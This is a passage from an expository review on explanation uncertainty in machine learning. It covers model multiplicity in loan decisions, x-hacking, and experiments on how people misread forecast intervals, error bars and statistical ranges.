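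Advice from three trees led to better decisions than advice from one, but five brought no further improvement. People relied too much on the advice when the trees agreed. Disagreement from a single tree reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding when to rely on the advice. This suggests that showing two contrasting explanations may help where a range summarising dozens of models would not, although the study did not test ranges.

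People may also resolve a disagreement by choosing the explanation that fits what they already believe. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023), domain experts trusted explanations that agreed with what they knew. Lay people's trust tended to follow how faithfully the explanation described the model, though not all of those results were significant. A loan officer who sees Alice's five runs might therefore pick the one that fits their experience at the bank and consider the question settled.

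None of these experiments reproduced Alice's situation, in which the decision stays the same and only the reasons change. Hwang and colleagues leave it to later research to determine how to communicate such variation to non-experts.

### What recent tools display

Software for viewing Rashomon sets is mostly for developers. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) presents a web tool that draws each model as a dot, positioned by two measures and coloured by a third. A heatmap version fills in the space between the dots. One plot compares 152 models. Five experts in data analysis and visualisation tried the tool, but no lay readers did. The experts liked its interactive controls but often mentioned that the dots overlapped.

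*Equally Good, Yet Different* (Woźnica, Rogalska and colleagues, 2026) presents ARSA ML, which works with software that trains many models automatically. It displays a heatmap of every feature's importance in every good model, along with the range of probabilities that the models give for each case. A public version explains the ideas with everyday examples instead of formal definitions and may suit non-experts better, but the paper reports no user test.

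The tool also measures how easily someone could choose a model for its explanation, a practice known as x-hacking. To calculate the score, it finds the feature that is among the most important in the largest share of good models, then subtracts that share from one. A score of 0.6 means that no feature is among the most important in more than 40% of the good models. Across 28 datasets, scores were usually close to zero for models from the program AutoGluon when the tolerance was small, and considerably higher for models from another program, H2O. Woźnica and colleagues measured importance in the same way for all AutoGluon models but used a different measure for H2O's neural networks, which may explain part of the gap.

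### Whether to show the variation to the applicant

The main reason to tell Alice about the variation is that a single run would give her false certainty. She might ask for a smaller loan after seeing only the first run, or build up her savings after seeing only the second, without knowing that the order of the reasons was unreliable. Secrecy would also make abuse easier, because a lender could rerun SHAP, or switch to another good model, until the reasons looked acceptable.

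Disagreement between models is more serious because another good model might have approved her. Such disagreement is common. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (Meyer, Kim and colleagues, 2024) cites estimates that, in a dataset on reoffending, equally good linear models gave conflicting predictions for 44% of people and equally good decision trees did so for 69%. US credit law requires lenders to justify a refusal, which is harder if an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant. Combining the models into one can hide the disagreement and make the decision harder to challenge.

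In a survey, Meyer and colleagues told 358 lay people that a second, equally good model disagreed with the first in some cases. Participants' average fairness ratings of the system did not change significantly. But they strongly opposed ignoring the disagreement or settling it at random, and preferred to leave such cases to a human expert.

Showing Alice the ranges could mislead her too. She might take variation between reruns for doubt about the refusal, even though the refusal was the same in every run. A wide range also gives her nothing to act on, because a contribution doesn't show what would happen if she changed the feature. A counterfactual interval would be more useful for deciding what to change.

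Lenders are also largely responsible for reducing the variation between reruns. On the loan-default data, explaining 9,000 predictions with samples of 100 took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds per applicant. If the time grows in proportion to the sample size, a sample of 1,600 would take less than three minutes per applicant. A lender can spend that long on an applicant it is about to refuse, and can then say plainly if the order of the remaining reasons is still uncertain.

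When equally good models disagree about whether to grant the loan, more computing cannot remove the disagreement. An applicant has a much stronger claim to be told about that disagreement, preferably with an offer of human review, than to be shown six ranges caused by sampling.

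## Why people misread intervals: shift planners and error-bar experiments

If a lender showed Alice six ranges, she would still have to read them correctly, and even professionals misread simpler ones. Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, showed 16 hospital staff members forecasts with a shaded band around them. Nearly all could tell which days needed a change of plan, but most had trouble telling which days had uncertain forecasts. The band was a prediction interval around the model's output, not a range for a feature, and the researchers drew it by hand to suit the study's questions. Older experiments with error bars and weather forecasts suggest why people make such mistakes and which of those mistakes a feature-level range might cause.

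### Forecasts for a hospital ward

Twelve of the participants were ward managers or their deputies, who regularly drew up shift plans, and four were registered nurses. The prototype forecast how much care patients would need on each shift over the next 30 days, and how many staff would be unexpectedly absent. A dark line showed the most likely value, and a lighter band around it showed the 95% prediction interval, which should contain the actual value 95 times out of 100.

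Every participant used three displays: the line alone, the line with the band, and the line with the band plus a chart of how well last month's forecasts had done. The order of the first two varied, but the third always came last. With each display, participants answered questions about the late shifts on 11 days in March. The table shows their average F1 scores, which combine the share of named days that were right with the share of right days that were named. A perfect answer scores 1, and an answer that names the only right day plus one wrong day scores 0.67.

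| Question | Line alone | With band | With band and past record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which days need action? | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| When is care demand lowest? | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| When are absences highest? | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| When is the care forecast least uncertain? | not asked | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| When is the absence forecast most uncertain? | not asked | 0.31 | 0.50 |

Participants often judged uncertainty by how high or low the band reached instead of how wide it was. Suppose the forecast for Monday is 5 absences with a band from 4 to 6, and the forecast for Thursday is 3 with a band from 1 to 5. Thursday is more uncertain because its band is twice as wide. A reader who goes by the highest point will wrongly call Monday more uncertain, and one who goes by the lowest point will wrongly call Thursday less uncertain. Other participants confused the band with the forecast itself.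 One asked, "What is the difference between this forecast uncertainty and the forecast?"

Both displays with bands had an information button, whose text explained that the dark line was the most likely forecast and that a wider band meant a less certain one. People made the same mistakes even after reading it, so the explanation was not enough to prevent them. We don't know whether it helped at all, because nobody saw the bands without it.

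The chart of past performance may have helped participants identify the day with the most uncertain absence forecast. The averages and their spread suggest that 7 of the 16 participants named that day when they saw the band alone, and 12 when they also saw the chart. The increase was statistically significant, but people who named the right day typically named a wrong one too. Participants were also answering the question for the second time when they saw the chart, and their score on the other uncertainty question fell.

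The same mistake on a contribution chart would lead readers to think the bar reaching furthest is the least certain. Suppose the floor area of the invented house contributes +40,000 euros with a range from +35,000 to +45,000, and its age contributes −15,000 with a range from −35,000 to +5,000. Age is far more uncertain, but floor area has the longer bar and the higher end point. Nobody appears to have tested whether people misread contribution ranges this way. The lay readers who did well with number lines in the loan study only had to check whether a value was inside a range, which is easier than comparing widths.

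### Lower confidence without worse answers

Participants rated their confidence in their decisions at 5.00 out of 7 with the line alone, 3.94 with the band, and 4.44 with the band and the past record. Confidence differed significantly between displays (F(2, 21.36) = 5.68, p = .011), mainly because it was lower with the band than with the line alone. The increase when the past record was added was not significant and may reflect practice.

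Confidence was not significantly related to performance on the three questions asked with every display (p = .232). Worse performance therefore doesn't explain why participants lost confidence, although a study of 16 people could miss a weak relationship.

Some loss of confidence may have been justified, since nobody can forecast sick leave exactly a month ahead. But planners can't direct their doubt at the uncertain days if they don't know which days those are. Many also didn't see what to do about the uncertainty. Of 44 remarks about the uncertainty display, 23 were negative and five positive. One planner gave a sensible response, saying they would schedule spare staff when uncertainty about absences was high. Nine participants wanted explanations with the forecasts, such as why the system had picked out a particular date.

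The participants wore eye-tracking glasses, but Rollwagen and colleagues report the results only for another task, so we don't know where people looked when they misread the bands. In that other task, the system suggested changes to a shift plan. When it gave a short reason for each suggestion, the median share of time people spent looking at the suggestions rose from 18.8% to 23.7%, and the share spent on the plan itself fell from 71.2% to 63.5%. People accepted about 4.5 of the six suggestions with or without the reasons. They seem to have read the reasons in place of some of their checking.

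### Error bars that researchers misjudge

People with statistical training also misread intervals. In *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, Belia, Fidler and colleagues (2005) asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medical journals to adjust an online chart of two averages with error bars until the difference between the averages was just statistically significant. Many of the 473 who responded had severe misconceptions about how error bars relate to significance, and did not properly distinguish between two common kinds of bar.

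One kind extends one standard error, s, either side of the average. The other shows a 95% confidence interval and extends 1.96 standard errors. For two independent averages with the same standard error, the difference is just significant when

difference = 1.96 × √(s² + s²) ≈ 2.77s

At that distance, two 95% intervals still overlap by more than half the length of one arm, while two standard-error bars are clearly separated. The same drawing can support opposite conclusions, because bars that just touch give a p-value of about 0.006 if they are confidence intervals and about 0.16 if they are standard errors.

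Readers often have to work out which kind of error bar they are looking at. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a count of error bars in *Nature Methods* in 2012. Of these, 49% showed standard errors, 42% showed standard deviations, which measure the spread of the data, and 5% came with no explanation.

The researchers in the 2005 study also overlooked whether the two averages were independent, which matters when comparing features' contributions too. Suppose three runs of an explanation method credit floor area with 10,000, 14,000 and 18,000 euros, and location with 8,000, 12,000 and 16,000. Floor area contributes 2,000 euros more in every run, but the ranges overlap so much that a reader may conclude that either feature could matter more. Cumming and Finch (2005), in *Inference by Eye*, advise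 readers to look for bars that relate directly to the effect of interest, which here would be a range for the difference between the two contributions.

More data can also narrow one kind of range and widen another. *Error bars in experimental biology* (Cumming, Fidler and Vaux) recommends larger samples because they make confidence intervals narrower, but as a sample grows, the distance between its lowest and highest values can only stay the same or grow. Similarly, trying more altered cases narrows the credible interval around a contribution, while adding more runs can widen the range from the lowest run to the highest but never narrow it. Ten times as much computing could therefore produce a narrower range or a wider one, depending on which kind the tool draws, so readers who judge a developer's thoroughness by the width could easily be wrong.

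### Values that seem likelier inside a bar

Drawing a range on top of a bar may create another error. Newman and Scholl (2012) reported that people shown an average as a bar think values inside the bar are more likely than values equally far above its end. If a bar for average height ends at 170 centimetres, 165 seems more likely than 175, even if the two are equally common. Okan, Garcia-Retamero and Cokely (2018), in *Biasing and debiasing health decisions with bar graphs*, call the bias robust and ran three experiments on how it might affect health decisions.

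Contribution bars start at zero, so this bias would make contributions seem smaller than they are. For a contribution of +40,000 with a range from +25,000 to +55,000, the lower half of the range is inside the bar and the upper half is outside. A biased reader would think 30,000 more likely than 50,000. For a negative contribution, the values closer to zero are inside the bar, so the reader would again underestimate its size. This is only an inference from charts of averages, but a designer can easily avoid the risk by drawing a dot instead of a bar, as Hofman and colleagues did in their experiments.

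Some readers also misread the end of the bar. *The Uniformity Fallacy* reports that when people were asked to draw the data behind a chart, one in five took the average for the outer limit of the data. With the same method, one in three assumed the data were spread about evenly over their whole range. Reimann, in *Perception of means in bar charts*, later found the bias towards values inside the bar but not the confusion about its end, so that confusion may depend more on the chart or the task.

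It is less clear what people assume about values within an interval. Some studies suggest that people think the values are spread fairly evenly. One of these, *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* (Rinne and Mazzocco, 2013), gave people prediction intervals for the annual rainfall of fictitious towns. In *Public Understanding of Visual Representations of Uncertainty in Temperature Forecasts* (2015), most people assumed something close to a bell curve, though those less comfortable with numbers assumed a flatter one. People also judged the same relative position in a range differently when the range was wider.

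Either assumption can be wrong for a contribution range, and both would be wrong for Alice's existing credit lines, where most runs gave a value at the very bottom of the range. For a counterfactual interval, it is right to ignore how values are distributed, because the middle is no more likely to work than the ends.

### A forecast interval read as the day's high and low

People may not realise that an interval shows uncertainty at all. In *Visualizing Uncertainty for Non-Expert End Users*, Joslyn and Savelli (2021) describe finding this in their own experiments. Participants saw a temperature forecast with a bracket marking the range that had an 80% chance of containing the actual temperature. A forecast daytime high of 41°F, for example, had a bracket from 38 to 44. Although a prominent key explained each number, 36% of participants took the top of the bracket for the daytime high and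 the bottom for the night-time low.

The researchers found the error only because they asked people for the most likely temperature. If they had asked how uncertain the forecast was, people would have learned from the question what the bracket meant. In many studies of uncertainty displays, participants learn this in advance, so those studies may underestimate how often users of a finished product would misread the display.

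The researchers then tried to fix the display with broken lines, a bar with blurred ends, a reversed bracket, and a key inside the forecast. In another version, they drew a line between the real day and night temperatures, so that people would have no reason to look for them in the bracket. They also replaced the bracket with a single temperature and a plus-or-minus number. People kept making the error, at about the same rate in most versions. When the researchers removed the graphic and gave the interval in words, 94% of people identified the right temperatures. According to the *Corrigendum* (2022) to their article, the text read, "80% chance that the daytime high will be between 38F and 44F."

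Joslyn and Savelli suggest that people prefer to read a graphic as showing one definite outcome because this takes less effort, especially when they have seen similar graphics before. Weather websites, for example, often show a day's high and low together. Experience can mislead even experts. The researchers cite a study in which a third of professional forecasters thought a stronger red on a map meant more rain, when it meant a higher chance of rain.

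A clinician could make the same mistake with a range beside "blood pressure", reading it as the patient's lowest and highest readings that day when it shows uncertainty about how much blood pressure contributed to the prediction. Nobody seems to have tested this, but some of the heart-failure professionals Haas and colleagues interviewed made a related error when they read the counterfactual table as a timeline. If familiarity with other kinds of range causes the mistake, domain experts may be more prone to it than lay readers, because they know more of them.

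Intervals are still useful despite these misreadings. *The Advantages of Predictive Interval Forecasts for Non‐Expert Users* reports three of the experiments. In them, people given intervals were better at spotting unreliable forecasts and more decisive than people given a single temperature. They also expected a narrower range of outcomes. People given only a single temperature already knew that forecasts can be wrong, and they overestimated the error.

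### Certainty about an average mistaken for certainty about a case

An interval can also lead people to expect too little variation. Hofman and colleagues asked people to imagine a contest in which the player who slides a boulder furthest wins 250 "Ice Dollars". Players could rent a special boulder. Slides with the ordinary boulder averaged 100 metres and slides with the special one 104, but individual slides varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of 15.3 metres. The special boulder would therefore win only slightly more than half the time:

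chance of winning = Φ(4 / (15.3 × √2)) ≈ 57%

Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below the given value.

One group saw 95% confidence intervals for each boulder's average distance, which extended only about a metre either side because each average came from 1,000 slides. Another group saw 95% prediction intervals for individual slides, which extended about 30 metres either side. Both charts summarised the same data. Among the 1,743 people who passed an attention check, those who saw confidence intervals put their chance of winning with the special boulder at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. They were also willing to pay 80 Ice Dollars to rent it, compared with 50 for the prediction-interval group, although the improvement was worth only 17.5 to a player maximising expected winnings.

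Adding text about both intervals to the caption narrowed the gap but did not close it. People who saw confidence intervals were then willing to pay 72, and those who saw prediction intervals 54. A second experiment, with 1,830 people in the analysis, drew the confidence intervals on the longer axis used for individual slides. For the same small effect, this lowered the average offer from 88 to 70, while people who saw prediction intervals offered 52. When Hofman and colleagues asked participants to build the distribution of slides themselves, those who had seen confidence intervals gave it a standard deviation of about 11 metres, well below the true 15.3.

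The closest equivalent in an explanation tool is a chart of a feature's average contribution over many cases. Suppose floor area changes the predicted price by 30,000 euros on average, and that average, taken over thousands of houses, is precise to within 1,000 euros. The change for an individual house might be anywhere from zero to 90,000. A homeowner who sees a range of 29,000 to 31,000 will probably expect the figure for their own home to fall within it. This prediction has not been tested on contribution charts, but the homeowner would be making the same inference that people made about the boulders.

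### Dots, animation and better wording

Displays that let people count outcomes have shown some promise. In a dot plot of bus arrival times, each of 20 dots might represent a 5% chance, so a reader can count how many fall after a given minute. In an experiment that Joslyn and Savelli review, dot plots and one type of curve led to better decisions about when to be at the stop, though a plain statement of the probability did about as well in some cases. In another experiment, people who had to combine conflicting sensor readings gave more suitable weight to the reliable ones when they saw dot plots than when they saw confidence intervals.

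For the age of the invented house, a contribution range from −35,000 to +5,000 could be drawn as 20 dots. If the range covers 90% of a bell curve, about two of the dots would be above zero. The dots would show at a glance that age probably lowered the price but might not have. There seems to be no test of dot plots for contributions, and violin plots failed in Wang and colleagues' pilot, which is a reason for caution about unfamiliar charts.

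Animation also lets people count outcomes. Each frame shows one random result, so the special boulder wins in some frames and loses in others. In the boulder experiment, people who saw the animation offered 49 Ice Dollars for the small improvement, about the same as those who saw static prediction intervals. The type of uncertainty shown therefore mattered more than whether the display was animated.

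The blurred bar was one of the designs that failed in the temperature experiments, even though fading out the ends of a range is a popular suggestion. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest colour-coded risk categories, worked examples, written warnings on very uncertain days, and details that appear only on request. They have not tested these ideas, and colours can also mislead people, as the forecasters who misread the rain map showed.

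A label may work better if it rules out a particular mistake. Hurricane maps often show a cone that widens as the storm's path becomes less certain, and many people think this means the storm is growing. In one study, telling people that the cone's width "tells you nothing about the size or intensity of the storm" reduced this error. The note in the shift-planning tool explained what width meant but did not warn people that the height of the band was irrelevant. A contribution range could similarly come with the sentence "This does not show what would happen if the floor area changed". That might prevent a common misreading, though it needs testing.

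Practice helped in the temperature experiments, since people made fewer errors after the first forecast. Having an experimenter read the key aloud did not help. People may understand an interval only after using it to answer a question, which would favour a short exercise over a longer explanation.

### Whether stating uncertainty lowers trust

Designers sometimes leave out ranges because they fear people will stop trusting the numbers. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. Participants read short texts about topics such as unemployment, migration and the number of tigers in India. Some saw only a figure, some also saw a numerical range, and others read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower. The table combines four of the experiments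 and gives each effect in standard deviations, compared with stating no uncertainty.

| Measure | Numerical range | Verbal statement |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived uncertainty of the number | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.21 |

An effect of −0.15 is small. If ratings follow a bell curve, a random person who saw the range would trust the number less than one who didn't about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the range had no effect. The fifth experiment involved 1,531 readers of a live BBC News article on unemployment. Adding "between 3.7% and 4.1%" to the rate of 3.9% made the figure seem slightly more uncertain, but did not significantly change trust in it or in the statisticians.

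In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) found much the same among 10,519 people, using statistics about COVID-19. A numerical range lowered trust in the number only slightly, if at all, and had no effect on trust in its source.

Averages can hide differences between readers. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes small focus groups about breast-cancer screening in which a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information. Women with more education were more accepting of the interval and generally wanted patients to see it.

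Stable trust also doesn't show that people understood the range. In one experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range around an unemployment figure and changed the verbal statements to match. This had no significant effect on how uncertain people thought the number was. Without context, readers may not know whether 71,000 people on either side of 1.48 million is a lot. Like many of the shift planners, the participants noticed the uncertainty but made little use of the width of the range.

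These experiments concerned official statistics, and people may react differently to a range from a machine-learning model. The study of shift planners offers a little direct evidence. Their average trust in the system was 4.97 with the line alone, 4.80 with the band, and 5.00 with the band and the past record, and these differences were not significant. With 16 participants, the study could have missed a moderate change, but the band lowered the planners' confidence in their own decisions more than their trust in the system.
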